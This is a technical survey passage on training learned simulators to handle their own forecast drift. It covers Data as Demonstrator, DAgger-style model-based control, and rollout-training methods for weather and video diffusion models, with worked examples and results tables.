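One could avoid the problem by choosing the model whose entire rollout comes closest to the recording. A sequence of three numbers is enough to show why this is hard. Let the recording be 1, 2, 3, and let the model multiply the current number by a constant, $x'=ax$. Starting from 1, the rollout is $a$, then $a^2$, and its squared error is

$$(a-2)^2+(a^2-3)^2.$$

This curve has two local minima. The lower one is at $a\approx1.752$, where the error is 0.066, and the other is at $a\approx-1.32$, where the error is 12.6. Gradient descent starting at $a=-1$ ends up at the higher one. The one-step error, $(a-2)^2+(2a-3)^2$, is a parabola, so it has only one minimum, which can be found with a formula.

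Longer rollouts make the multi-step error harder to minimize, because the prediction at step $t$ depends on $a^t$, or on the $t$-th power of a matrix if the model has several variables. Ribeiro and colleagues bounded how steeply this error can change as the parameters change. Over $N$ simulated steps, the maximum slope can grow as fast as $L^{2N}$ when $L>1$, in proportion to $N$ when $L=1$, and not at all when $L<1$. For $L=1.1$ and $N=100$, $L^{2N}$ is about 190 million. The curvature can grow faster still, as $L^{3N}$, so the error surface may have many local minima close together. Their remedy is multiple shooting, which cuts the recording into short segments, simulates each from its own adjustable starting state, and requires the end of each segment to meet the start of the next. If the ends meet, the result equals one long simulation.

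For neural networks, the standard tool is backpropagation through time, which uses the chain rule to trace each error back through earlier steps. It has worked very well for text and speech, but its gradients can shrink or grow exponentially with the length of the rollout. It also requires a differentiable model, so it cannot train a random forest.

Another option is to fit a separate model for each distance, mapping $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$, $x_t$ to $x_{t+2}$, and so on. No model then uses its own output, but the number of parameters grows with the horizon. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026) worked out the trade-off for linear systems in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*. If the model's input is the full state, one-step fitting makes the best use of limited data, followed by fitting a one-step model to the multi-step error, then by fitting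 separate models. If part of the state is hidden and the model is fit as though its input were complete, an error remains even with unlimited data, and the order reverses.

In one example from Somalwar and colleagues, a system has two variables and the model sees only a noisy reading of one. The effect of past states is multiplied by 0.9 at each step in the true system, but by 0.99 in the model that the one-step fit converges to, so the model's forecasts stay wrong for much longer. The model $x'=ax$ has a similar defect, since no value of $a$ reproduces the sequence 1, 2, 3. Somalwar and colleagues cite Data as Demonstrator as a way to handle true systems that lie outside the model class, but they don't analyse it.

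### A pendulum off its circle

To correct a drifted rollout, DAgger would put the real system in the predicted state $\hat x_t$ and observe what it does next. Venkatraman gives two reasons why this is often infeasible. Getting the system into that state may be expensive or dangerous, as with a helicopter that the model has predicted upside down. The state may also be physically impossible. A pendulum bob on a string of length 1 always stays on a circle of radius 1, but a model that predicts the bob's two coordinates has no built-in constraint on the string's length. It may place the bob at $(0.9,-0.6)$, which is 1.08 from the pivot, so the real pendulum can't be released from there.

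Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, introduced Data as Demonstrator (DaD), which uses the training data as the "demonstrator". If the model's rollout has drifted to $\hat x_t$ at step $t$, DaD trains the model to map $\hat x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$, the recorded state at the next step.

The pair $(\hat x_t,x_{t+1})$ is a closed-loop sample, a training pair whose input comes from the model's own rollout and whose target comes from recorded data. Its target is a recovery target, because a model that hits it is back on the recorded trajectory. The algorithm has five steps:

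1. Put all recorded pairs $(x_t,x_{t+1})$ into a dataset $\mathcal D$ and fit a first model.
2. Start the current model at the first state of each recording and roll it out for the length of that recording.
3. Pair each predicted state $\hat x_t$ with the recorded next state $x_{t+1}$.
4. Add these pairs to $\mathcal D$ and fit a new model to the whole of it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for $N$ rounds and return the model with the lowest multi-step error on validation recordings.

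The real system doesn't have to run again. A recording of 30 states gives 29 pairs, and each round adds 28 closed-loop samples. After 20 rounds, the recorded pairs make up about 5% of the data.

### The method on three numbers

For the sequence 1, 2, 3, the recorded pairs are $(1,2)$ and $(2,3)$. The least-squares fit of $x'=ax$ is

$$a=\frac{1\cdot2+2\cdot3}{1^2+2^2}=1.6.$$

Its rollout is 1.6, 2.56, which falls short of 2, 3. The prediction at step 1 was 1.6 and the recording at step 2 is 3, so DaD adds the pair $(1.6,3)$ and fits again:

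$$a=\frac{1\cdot2+2\cdot3+1.6\cdot3}{1^2+2^2+1.6^2}=\frac{12.8}{7.56}\approx1.693.$$

The new rollout is 1.693, 2.867. A further round adds $(1.693,3)$ and gives $a\approx1.715$, and if one keeps going, $a$ approaches $\sqrt3\approx1.732$.

| Fit | $a$ | Rollout | Multi-step squared error | One-step squared error on recorded pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 1.600 | 1.600, 2.560 | 0.354 | 0.200 |
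| DaD, one round | 1.693 | 1.693, 2.867 | 0.112 | 0.243 |
| DaD, two rounds | 1.715 | 1.715, 2.940 | 0.085 | 0.266 |
| DaD, many rounds | 1.732 | 1.732, 3.000 | 0.072 | 0.287 |
| Best possible rollout | 1.752 | 1.752, 3.071 | 0.066 | 0.316 |

DaD comes close to the best rollout using only least-squares fits, without searching the curve with two minima. The one-step error on the recorded pairs rises throughout, so choosing a model by that measure would mean picking the one with the worst forecasts in the table.

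The recovery target differs from what the real system would do. If the sequence goes up by 1 at each step, the true successor of 1.6 is 2.6, but DaD trains the model to output 3, which includes 0.4 to make up for the earlier shortfall. This correction is useful here because the model class cannot express "add 1". If the model were $x'=ax+b$, the one-step fit would be $a=1$, $b=1$, the rollout would match the recording exactly, and the closed-loop samples would be copies of the recorded pairs.

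### DaD as a case of DAgger

DaD inherits its guarantee from DAgger, and the proof consists of matching up the parts:

| In DAgger | In DaD |
|---|---|
| State | The model's latest prediction $\hat x_t$ |
| Policy | The one-step model $\hat f$ |
| Action | The predicted next state |
| Environment | A rule that copies the output to the next input |
| Expert's label | The recorded state $x_{t+1}$ |
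| Expert's share of control after the first round | Zero |

Ross and colleagues had already treated their handwriting task as imitation learning, with trivial dynamics that only pass on earlier predictions. Each letter in that task came with its own image, whereas forecasting gives the model no new input to help correct its errors.

Each refit on the pooled data is a Follow-The-Leader step, so the no-regret argument carries over. Let $P_f$ be the distribution of predicted states and matching recorded targets that arises when model $f$ rolls out, and let $\varepsilon_N$ be the loss of the best single model in hindsight, as for DAgger. Venkatraman and colleagues proved that, with a bounded loss, some model $\hat f$ among those DaD produces satisfies

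$$E_{P_{\hat f}}[\ell_{\hat f}]\le\varepsilon_N+o(1),$$

where the last term vanishes as $N$ grows. For linear or kernel models with a regularised squared loss, about $T$ rounds are enough, up to logarithmic factors, for the total error over $T$ steps to be at most of order $T\varepsilon_N$. DAgger's factor $u$ for recoverability does not appear, because the loss is already the forecast error that one wants to reduce.

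This bound is linear in $T$ and the earlier one was exponential, but their one-step errors are computed on different states. The $\varepsilon$ in the exponential bound covers only recorded states, while the loss $\varepsilon_N$ also covers every state the rollouts reached. With $L=1.1$, an early model may put the van a kilometre off the road after 100 steps, and its recovery targets are then a kilometre away too. No reasonable model fits such samples, so $\varepsilon_N$ is large and the bound, though still true, is of little use.

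### One state, two targets

A driving expert gives the same answer for a given state whenever it comes up, but DaD takes its targets from a recording, so they also depend on the step number. DaD's time-alignment assumption is that the state recorded at step $t+1$ is the right next output for whatever state the model has reached at step $t$.

When two rollouts pass through the same state at different steps, or next to different recordings, the targets can conflict. Suppose a second recording contains the pair $(1.6,2.6)$. The dataset then contains both 3 and 2.6 as targets for the input 1.6. The best single prediction is 2.8, with a squared error of 0.04 on each target, and a more flexible model cannot do better. For the pendulum, the conflict comes from timing. If the predicted pendulum swings slightly too slowly, it reaches the bottom late and its recovery target is a jump to catch up, while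 a recording that passes the same point on schedule gives an ordinary step as the target.

Conflicts like these raise $\varepsilon_N$ but don't invalidate the theorem. According to Venkatraman, either overlapping samples with conflicting targets prevent the learner from finding a good model, or the theorem guarantees one.

A simple way to reduce the conflicts is to give the model the step number. Koesdwiady and Karray (2018), in *New Results on Multi-Step Traffic Flow Prediction*, did this in a method called Conditional DaD. They argue that a rollout has drifted further by step 8 than by step 1, so the model should be able to learn a different correction for each step. They forecast traffic flow on a Californian freeway over eight 15-minute steps, training on data from January to August 2011 and testing on data from 2012. All the methods used the same kind of small neural network, and flows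 were scaled from 0 to 1.

| Method | Mean squared error over eight steps |
|---|---|
| One-step model, rolled out | 0.0101 |
| DaD | 0.0092 |
| Separate model for each step | 0.0090 |
| Separate models that also see the earlier predictions | 0.0082 |
| Conditional DaD | 0.0078 |

Plain DaD was clearly better than the rolled-out model in the early steps, but its squared error was higher at step 8. Its average absolute error was lower at all eight steps, which suggests that it made a few large mistakes late in the forecast. Giving the model the step number removed the problem. The comparison covers one freeway and one kind of network, and the differences between the better methods are small. The step number does not help the model beyond the longest rollout in its training data.

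The assumption fails more seriously when the system is random. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) uses the example of a fair coin that is tossed once and then left alone. A perfect model samples heads or tails at random and then keeps that side, so in half of all rollouts its side differs from the recorded one. If the model has tails and the recording has heads, the closed-loop sample has tails as its input and heads as its target. The perfect model therefore has a non-zero error on these samples, and refitting on them would produce a model in which the coin sometimes turns over by itself.

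The error arises because the model's toss and the real one are independent, and a mismatch between them looks the same as a mistake. Talvitie notes that this affects every method that compares sampled rollouts with recorded ones, and he restricts the rest of his analysis to deterministic environments. The models in the 2015 experiments predict a single next state instead of sampling, so they would avoid the false flip by predicting a value halfway between heads and tails, which is not a state the coin can be in. Traffic raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, since a car at a junction may reasonably turn either way.

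### Reused recordings and long drifts

The theorem also assumes an unlimited supply of entirely new recordings in each round. In practice, Venkatraman and colleagues saved data by using one batch of recordings for all rounds. Venkatraman describes this as the usual practice for SEARN, forward training and DAgger as well, but reuse goes further in DaD. Each round of DaD adds new inputs but keeps the same recorded states as targets, whereas another kart lap in DAgger brought new images with new labels. The finite-sample argument for DAgger relies on scoring each policy on rollouts it hasn't trained on, but a DaD model has already trained on every target that its predictions are compared with in the next round. A flexible learner could memorise how to return to these particular recordings without learning anything that applies to others. Step 5 of the algorithm guards against this by selecting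 the model based on its error on recordings outside the training set. This selection is needed anyway because the multi-step error does not fall in every round.

In a long rollout, a few badly drifted states can dominate a squared loss, because a 2-metre correction at the end counts 400 times as much as a 10 cm correction near the beginning. Venkatraman recommends leaving out samples that have drifted too far, on the grounds that the finished model shouldn't reach those states. This also keeps the loss bounded, as the theorem requires. But if the finished model does reach them, it won't have been trained to recover. Rollouts can also start from later points in each recording, which yields more samples with small drifts.

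Later users of DaD have also adapted the training target. *Machine-learning energy-preserving nonlocal closures for turbulent fluid flows and inertial tracers* (2021) uses neural networks to supply a missing term in the equations for an averaged flow. With networks trained on single steps, the averaged equations became unstable when run forward in time. The remedy was a version of DaD with an error tolerance, in which the prediction has to match the recorded flow again after a certain number of time steps.

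### Experiments on machines and moving pictures

Venkatraman and colleagues tested DaD on three simulated machines and five kinds of video. The pendulum and the cart-pole (a cart with a pole hinged on top) moved without control, and each provided 1,000 recordings of 30 steps. The helicopter's state had 21 numbers. A fixed controller tried to make it hover from random starting points, and the model had to learn the controller's effect from the states.

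The videos came from the internet, lasted from a few minutes to half an hour, and showed a waving flag, waves on a beach, a fireplace, an oil pumpjack and a wind farm. The researchers kept every fifth frame, compressed the frames with principal component analysis, and cut the result into recordings of 16 to 26 steps, or roughly three to five seconds.

DaD ran with two learners, kernel regression and a random forest. The program approximated kernel regression with random Fourier features, turning each state into sines and cosines of 500 random frequencies and fitting a linear model to them. Exact kernel regression would have become too slow because the dataset grows in every round. The random forest averages many decision trees, and backpropagation through time cannot train it.

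The table gives the multi-step error on the held-out 10% of recordings, as a percentage of the signal's typical size. A forecast of all zeros would therefore score 100.

| System | Fourier features: one-step | With DaD | Reduction | Random forest: one-step | With DaD | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 6.0 | 3.3 | 44.7% | – | – | – |
| Cart-pole | 19.7 | 8.5 | 57.1% | 18.2 | 11.9 | 34.7% |
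| Helicopter | 44.2 | 25.3 | 42.8% | 33.9 | 33.8 | 0.33% |
| Flag | 80.7 | 67.2 | 16.7% | 86.3 | 29.4 | 66.0% |
| Beach | 48.0 | 38.4 | 20.0% | 88.8 | 21.5 | 75.8% |
| Fireplace | 92.8 | 81.4 | 12.3% | 97.3 | 91.2 | 6.23% |
| Pumpjack | 18.6 | 15.4 | 17.0% | – | – | – |
| Wind farm | 39.8 | 38.8 | 2.57% | – | – | – |

DaD lowered the error on every system, but the size of the improvement depended as much on the learner as on the system. On the flag and the beach, the random forest improved far more than the Fourier model. On the helicopter, the forest did not improve, while the Fourier model improved by 42.8% and overtook it. Random forests tend to overfit as the rounds go on, and Venkatraman had to limit the size of their trees more and more. The forest may have memorised corrections for the helicopter's training recordings that did not help on other recordings.

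The wind farm improved little because the one-step model had already captured the turning blades, and what remained was mostly background clouds. The fireplace is the least convincing case. Principal component analysis normally shifts the data so that the average frame is zero, in which case always predicting the average frame would score about 100. Even with DaD, the fireplace scored 81 and 91. Its frames looked crisper and more like fire, but they matched the actual frames poorly.

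The one-step loss on the pooled dataset rose over the first rounds and then levelled off. It rose partly for the reason shown in the three-number example, where each fit lost some accuracy on the recorded pairs. The levelling off indicates that the models had stopped producing new kinds of drift.

All these tests compared DaD only with the same learner given one-step training. They therefore show that closed-loop samples improve a one-step model, but not how DaD compares with separate models for each step, multiple shooting or backpropagation through time. On the freeway data, separate models did slightly better than plain DaD.

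### An unstable model of a slot car

The effect of DaD's corrections on a model is easiest to see in linear systems, where a single number determines whether rollouts explode. In the 2014 workshop paper *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues applied DaD to subspace identification, a standard method for fitting a linear model with a hidden state. DaD adjusted only the matrix that carries the hidden state forward. They tested it on a simulated cart-pole and on two runs of a real slot car. An overhead camera recorded the slot car's position on the track as a number between 0 and 1.

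| System | Error at 50 steps, without and with DaD | Error at 300 steps, without and with DaD |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 33.5, 24.3 | 222.9, 165.4 |
| Slot car, run 1 | 0.0125, 0.0120 | 0.5406, 0.0293 |
| Slot car, run 2 | 0.0073, 0.0068 | 0.0087, 0.0079 |

On run 1, the original model was almost as accurate as the DaD model at 50 steps, but after 300 it was off by more than half the length of the track. In the long run, each step multiplies errors in the worst direction by the largest eigenvalue of the model's matrix. That eigenvalue was 1.0122 for the original model, which multiplies an error by about 38 over 300 steps, and 0.9986 for the DaD model, which shrinks an error to about two thirds. On run 2, the original model was better at some horizons, and the DaD model was better at long ones.

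DaD affects a model's stability through the training samples it adds, since it has no rule against unstable models. When a rollout grows too large, the recorded states are closer to zero than the model's next predictions, so refitting shrinks the matrix. In the three-number example, the rollout was too small, so refitting raised $a$ from 1.6. Venkatraman and colleagues found that DaD generally moved the largest eigenvalue closer to 1, the boundary between forecasts that grow without limit and forecasts that decay to zero.

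## Learned simulators for control, physics and video, 2012 to 2026

The DaD models of 2015 were used only to forecast. When a planning program uses a learned model to choose actions, the model's errors also affect which states the real system visits.

### Planning with an imperfect model

In model-based reinforcement learning, one fits a model to data from the real system, and a planner then computes the policy that performs best according to the model. Suppose a helicopter's recorded flights contain no steep banking, and the model wrongly predicts that steep banking keeps the helicopter in place. The planner may then choose steep banking, and the helicopter will spend its time in states that the data doesn't cover.

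Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put a bound on the damage. Let $\nu$ be the exploration distribution, meaning the distribution of states and actions in the data, and let $\varepsilon$ be the model's average prediction error on it. For the planner's policy $\hat\pi$ and any competing policy $\pi'$,

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi')+\frac{c_{\hat\pi}+c_{\pi'}}{2}\,H\varepsilon,$$

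leaving out a term for the planner's own mistakes. The constant $H$ grows with how far ahead costs matter. The number $c_\pi$ is the largest factor by which $\pi$ visits any state and action more often than $\nu$ does. If steep banking makes up 0.1% of the data and 10% of the policy's flying time, $c_{\hat\pi}$ is at least 100. The factor $c_{\pi'}$ is unavoidable, because one can't expect to match a policy that goes where nobody collected data. But $c_{\hat\pi}$ depends on a policy that nobody knows until the planner has finished, and it can be arbitrarily large.

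Ross and Bagnell removed $c_{\hat\pi}$ with a version of DAgger in which the real system takes the place of the expert:

1. Plan with the current model to get a policy $\pi_n$.
2. Collect transitions from the real system, half by running $\pi_n$ and half by sampling from $\nu$.
3. Add them to all earlier data, fit a new model and repeat.

The label for each state and action is whatever the system did next. The bound becomes

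$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi')+c_{\pi'}H(\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is now the best policy of the sequence, $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single model on the pooled data and $\gamma_N$ is the average regret. The gap between two policies depends on half the sum of the model's errors on their states. The error on the states of $\pi'$ is at most $c_{\pi'}$ times the error on $\nu$. Since $c_{\pi'}$ is at least 1, half the sum is at most $c_{\pi'}$ times the error on an even mixture of $\nu$ and the states of $\pi_n$, which is exactly the data that the algorithm collects.

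An earlier method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used expert flights only in the first round. If every round adds the same amount of data, those flights make up 2% of the data after 50 rounds, and a model too simple to fit everything will lose accuracy on them.

The test required a simulated helicopter, later used in the DaD experiments, to hover under random forces. In one version, controls took effect one step late. The linear model could not represent this delay because its input was only the current state. Ross and Bagnell tried three exploration distributions. DAgger found a good controller with all three, but a model fitted once to exploration data alone worked with only one of them in each version of the task. DAgger also eventually outperformed a controller computed from the true equations, linearised around the hovering position. The noise often pushed the helicopter far from that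 position, and DAgger fitted its linear model to the states the helicopter reached. Abbeel and Ng's method improved at first and then levelled off.

### Rollout corrections inside the loop

This loop trains the model on single real transitions, but a hovering test lasts 400 steps and the planner needs predictions far ahead. *Improved Learning of Dynamics for Control* (Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues, 2016) therefore added DaD to the model-fitting step. The method, DaD+Control, runs the model forward from the first state of a recorded run, using the recorded controls $u_t$. It then trains the model to map each predicted state and recorded control, $(\hat x_t,u_t)$, to the recorded next state $x_{t+1}$. The outer loop collects new runs of the real system, and the inner DaD loop creates extra training data from each run.

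The method pairs $\hat x_t$ with the recorded control, because the recorded next state would not be a sensible target for a different control chosen by the policy. Forecasts are also less accurate when actions depend on predicted states. Lambert, Wilcox and colleagues found in *Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a model of a simulated cart-pole made larger errors when the controller recomputed each action from the predicted state than when the model received the true actions.

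Venkatraman kept the rollouts shorter than the control task, because closed-loop samples cost some one-step accuracy and a bad early action can be disastrous for an unstable machine. He compared the full method with the same loop without DaD on two simulated systems and two robots:

| System | Controller | Effect of adding DaD |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up, simulated | Plan around a nominal swing | Lower cost, with a smaller gain when the controls were noisy |
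| Helicopter hover, simulated | Feedback from the current state | Much lower cost |
| Videre Erratic, a wheeled robot | Fixed sequence of velocities | Clear gain |
| Baxter, a robot arm with seven joints | Feedback from the current state | Small gain |

Each chart is scaled to the highest cost observed, so the results show how the methods rank but not the gains in physical units. The wheeled robot had only three trials, and each of the other systems had five. The wheeled robot had the most to gain from accurate long forecasts, since it carried out its whole plan without checking where it was. The arm could correct itself at every step, and its motors were noisy. Noise weakens DaD because the same controls no longer produce the same run, so each correction partly fits a random disturbance.

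On the helicopter, the loop without DaD often failed to find a stable controller when the exploration flights used random controls, but with DaD it found one using either random or expert exploration. DaD made no significant difference when no exploration data was added after the first round, so it doesn't replace Ross and Bagnell's even split between exploration data and data from the current controller.

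### A game in which the one-step model fails

Talvitie had proposed the same kind of training for planning in 2014, under the name hallucinated replay. His model trains on states it sampled itself, with the real system's next state as the target. In a game called Shooter, he showed that two models with the same one-step error can differ greatly in how useful they are for planning.

A spaceship at the bottom of the screen fires at three targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point, a hit adds 10, and a hit in the same column as the target's bullseye adds 10 more. The bullseyes move back and forth. The model predicts each pixel from a 7 by 7 patch of the previous image, so when a bullseye is in the middle of its target, the model cannot predict which way the bullseye will move next. The model can predict everything else perfectly.

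This flaw does more harm than the expected loss of a few bonus points. When the model with the lowest possible one-step error takes its own images as input, a misplaced bullseye makes its next input unlike any image in its training data. The model makes more mistakes on that image, and within a few steps whole targets disappear. A planner that uses this model therefore predicts little reward from shooting. Another model in the same class makes the same mistakes on real images but predicts a sensible target when given a damaged one.

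Talvitie proved that the second kind of accuracy is more closely tied to planning. Let $o_t$ be the probability that the model mispredicts step $t$ from the real state, and $h_t$ the probability that it does so from its own sampled state. Suppose the environment is deterministic, every reward lies between 0 and $M$, and the planner's simulated actions do not depend on the state. Then the error in the value the model assigns to a simulated run of $T$ steps is at most

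$$2M\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^t h_t\;\le\;\frac{2M}{1-\gamma}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(\gamma^t-\gamma^T)\,o_t,$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. In the Shooter experiments, $\gamma$ was 0.9 and $T$ was 15. If a model errs 1% of the time from real states, the right-hand side is $0.81M$. If it also errs only 1% of the time from its own states, the left-hand side is $0.14M$, about a sixth as much. The one-step bound has to assume that a model never recovers from its first error.

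In the experiment, the planner chose each action by simulating 50 random runs of 15 steps. With moving bullseyes, the model class contained no perfect model. Hallucinated training, which uses closed-loop samples, led to good play in this case, while training on real states did not. With fixed bullseyes, the class did contain a perfect model, and training on real states did better because closed-loop samples slowed learning.

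The successful version used a separate model for each step of a simulated run, just as forward training uses a separate policy for each step. When Talvitie used one model for all steps, play improved while training rollouts were short and then collapsed as they got longer, even though a perfect model was available. If the model's own image has lost a target that is still present in the real game, training on this pair teaches the model that targets can appear from nowhere, which makes its images worse in the next round. The better results with short rollouts support Venkatraman's advice to leave out badly drifted samples.

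Lambert and colleagues avoid feeding predictions back into the model by training a network to predict the state $h$ steps ahead directly from the current state, $h$ and the controller's parameters. A recording of $L$ steps yields about $L^2/2$ training pairs, because any state can be paired with any later one. Beyond about 50 steps, the network's predictions were 5 to 10 times more accurate than those of one-step models on simulated and real machines. The method requires a controller that a few fixed parameters can describe, so a planner cannot use it to test an arbitrary sequence of actions.

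### Noise, the pushforward trick and full unrolling

Networks that simulate fluids or the weather predict a whole field of values, such as wind speed at every point of a grid, and a simulation may take hundreds of steps. Developers have used three main methods to train these networks to handle their own errors. *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, by Alvaro Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, popularized the simplest in 2020, which is to add random noise to the recorded inputs. *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers*, by Johannes Brandstetter, Daniel Worrall and Max Welling, introduced the pushforward trick in 2022. This method runs the network for one or more steps, uses its output as the next input and adjusts the network only for its error on the last step. The third method, full unrolling, uses backpropagation through time to adjust the network for its errors on all steps.

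| Method | Input | Target | Gradient path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step training | Recorded state | Recorded next state | One step |
| Injected noise | Recorded state plus random noise | Recorded next state | One step |
| DaD | State predicted by the current or an earlier model | Recorded next state | One step |
| Pushforward trick | State predicted by the current model | Recorded next state | Last step only |
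| Full unrolling | Recorded first state, then the model's predictions | Every recorded state in the stretch | All steps |

The pushforward trick is close to DaD with fresh samples at every update and no stored dataset. The sequence 1, 2, 3 and the model $x'=ax$ from the previous section show how the methods differ. One-step training gave $a=1.6$, so the model's first prediction was 0.4 too low. Now add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to the inputs 1 and 2. In expectation, the best fit becomes

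$$a=\frac{1\cdot2+2\cdot3}{1^2+2^2+2\times0.4^2}\approx1.504.$$

The noise has made $a$ smaller, although the rollout was already too low. Noise shrinks $a$ whichever way the model drifts, which is the right correction when rollouts grow too fast, as with the slot car, but the wrong one here.

Over a two-step rollout, full unrolling minimises $(a-2)^2+(a^2-3)^2$. The pushforward trick treats the first output as a fixed input when it adjusts $a$ to reduce the second error. If the ordinary first-step error is added, the method settles where $(a-2)+a(a^2-3)=0$, at $a\approx1.769$.

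| Method | $a$ | Rollout | Multi-step squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 1.600 | 1.600, 2.560 | 0.354 |
| Injected noise | 1.504 | 1.504, 2.261 | 0.792 |
| DaD, many rounds | 1.732 | 1.732, 3.000 | 0.072 |
| Pushforward trick | 1.769 | 1.769, 3.130 | 0.070 |
| Full unrolling | 1.752 | 1.752, 3.071 | 0.066 |

After $t$ steps the prediction is $a^t$, and its derivative with respect to $a$ is $ta^{t-1}$ because the model has applied $a$ at each of the $t$ steps. The pushforward trick differentiates through only the last step, so it ignores how changing an early output could make later predictions easier. But it keeps the intermediate calculations of one step in memory instead of $t$, and its gradient can't explode along the rollout.

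### Why long unrolling blurs forecasts

Suppose a storm is equally likely to be over one of two cities in three days. A forecast that puts it over one city is right half the time. When it is wrong, it has a squared error of 1 at each city, so its expected error is 1. A forecast of half a storm over each city always has an error of $2\times0.5^2=0.5$. Training on squared error therefore favours the blurred forecast, even though half-storms never occur. There is little doubt about where the storm will be six hours ahead, so training on single six-hour steps produces less blur. Training on forecasts unrolled over several days favours blur, and because the same network makes every step, it then blurs every step. Talvitie's coin example has the same problem, with a prediction halfway between heads and tails.

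GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, forecasts the weather in steps of six hours. In the last stage of training, Remi Lam and colleagues unrolled it for up to 12 steps, or three days. This made forecasts for later days more accurate on average but also blurrier.

A successor, GenCast, avoids the trade-off by sampling. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2025), Ilan Price and colleagues trained it on single 12-hour steps to generate one possible next state of the weather, rather than the average. Running it many times gives a set of sharp forecasts that put the storm in different places. GenCast was more accurate than the leading European ensemble forecast on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. A 15-day forecast takes only 30 steps, so this result doesn't show that one-step training would be enough for simulators that run much longer.

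### Drifted frames have no paired target

GenCast is a diffusion model, as are most current video generators. The network in a diffusion model learns to recover recorded frames that have been mixed with random noise. To generate a frame, it starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. An autoregressive video model does this for a short chunk of frames at a time, using the earlier chunks as context. When it learns only from recorded context, its own videos soon drift. Colours become too strong, details smooth out and movement slows.

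The video model's training loss needs a particular clean frame for each context. If the model generates a woman turning left where the recording has her turning right, the recorded next frame does not continue the generated video, and training on that pair would teach the model to make people jump abruptly from one pose to another. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Forcing* that targets for the states of a model's own rollouts are generally unavailable. Po, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *BAgger* that an expert can steer a car back into its lane but cannot feasibly draw the frames that would undo a gradual loss of quality.

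Po and colleagues found a substitute by playing the model's videos backwards. They start each video from a real chunk and let the model generate the next six, which get steadily worse, so the reversed video begins with bad frames and ends with real ones. Its first four chunks are the context and its last three are the targets. The researchers tell the model in the prompt that the video runs in reverse. Each round adds 27,000 such videos to 55,000 real ones, and they train a new model on everything collected so far.

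Drift was the image-quality score of the first fifth of a 50-second video minus the average for the whole video. It was 7.34 with no corrections, 11.83 after one round, 5.92 after two and 3.57 after three. The first round overcorrected and produced pale colours, so a single round would have suggested that the method doesn't work. Only the last of the three target chunks is real, and the model generates the other two. The method also assumes that a reversed video is as plausible as a normal one, which holds for someone walking but not for milk being poured.

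### Self Forcing

Self Forcing (Xun Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a video model without paired targets. The model generates a whole video from its own earlier chunks, and the loss compares the distribution of such videos with the distribution a larger model has learned. *Trajectory Forcing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this training signal, known as distribution matching distillation. A frozen teacher network provides the direction in which to change a generated video to make it more likely under the teacher's distribution. A critic network, which keeps training on the student's own videos, provides the corresponding direction for the student's distribution. The correction is the difference between the two directions. If a woman in the generated video turns left, the correction doesn't push her to the right as long as a left turn is also likely under the teacher's distribution.

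The student's gradient passes through only one randomly chosen denoising step per rollout and not through the stored context from earlier chunks, so the gradient path is nearly as short as in the pushforward trick.

The student has 1.3 billion parameters and the teacher has 14 billion. On the automatic benchmark VBench, Self Forcing scored 84.31 for five-second videos, compared with 83.37 for the original 1.3-billion-parameter model. The original model generates all frames together, so it can use later frames to shape earlier ones. Self Forcing produced 17 frames a second, compared with the original model's 0.78, mostly because it needs only four denoising steps.

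The teacher limits what the student can learn because it works on five-second videos and gives no direct signal about what happens after that. Po and colleagues also object that this type of loss favours the most typical videos and can suppress variety. In their test with 50-second videos, Self Forcing scored higher than BAgger on single-frame quality (64.81 against 59.38) but lower on motion (73.93 against 87.59), and its later frames were nearly still.

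### Resampling Forcing

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling*, kept the recorded target by limiting how far the context can drift. Their method, Resampling Forcing, works as follows:

1. Add noise to a recorded frame, up to a random level $t_s$ between 0 (none) and 1 (pure noise).
2. Let the current model remove the noise, using the damaged versions of the earlier frames as context.
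3. Use the result as the context for later frames, without passing gradients through it.
4. Train the model to predict the recorded frames from this damaged context.

If the noise in step 1 is moderate, the model's own errors appear in the woman's face and the colours, but she still turns right, so the recorded next frame is still a proper continuation. With $t_s=0$, the method is the same as training on recorded context. If $t_s$ is close to 1, the frame has little connection to the recording and the problem of the missing target returns. Guo and colleagues drew $t_s$ mostly from the middle of the range, with a median of 0.375. They started with 10,000 steps of ordinary training because the errors of an untrained network are useless as examples.

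In a direct comparison on 15-second videos, the score for temporal quality was 87.15 with noise added to the context and 90.46 with Resampling Forcing. It was 88.01 when the model damaged each frame separately, so that errors did not build up from frame to frame. Random noise was thus a poor imitation of the model's errors, as in the example with three numbers.

The next table gives scores for three parts of a 15-second video. LongLive, another method with a 14-billion-parameter teacher, generates long videos during training but applies the teacher to five-second pieces.

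| Method | Temporal quality, 0–5 s | 5–10 s | 10–15 s | Visual quality, 0–5 s | 5–10 s | 10–15 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self Forcing | 90.03 | 84.27 | 84.26 | 67.12 | 66.18 | 63.04 |
| LongLive | 81.84 | 81.72 | 84.57 | 66.56 | 67.05 | 67.17 |
| Resampling Forcing | 91.20 | 90.44 | 89.74 | 64.72 | 64.03 | 63.99 |

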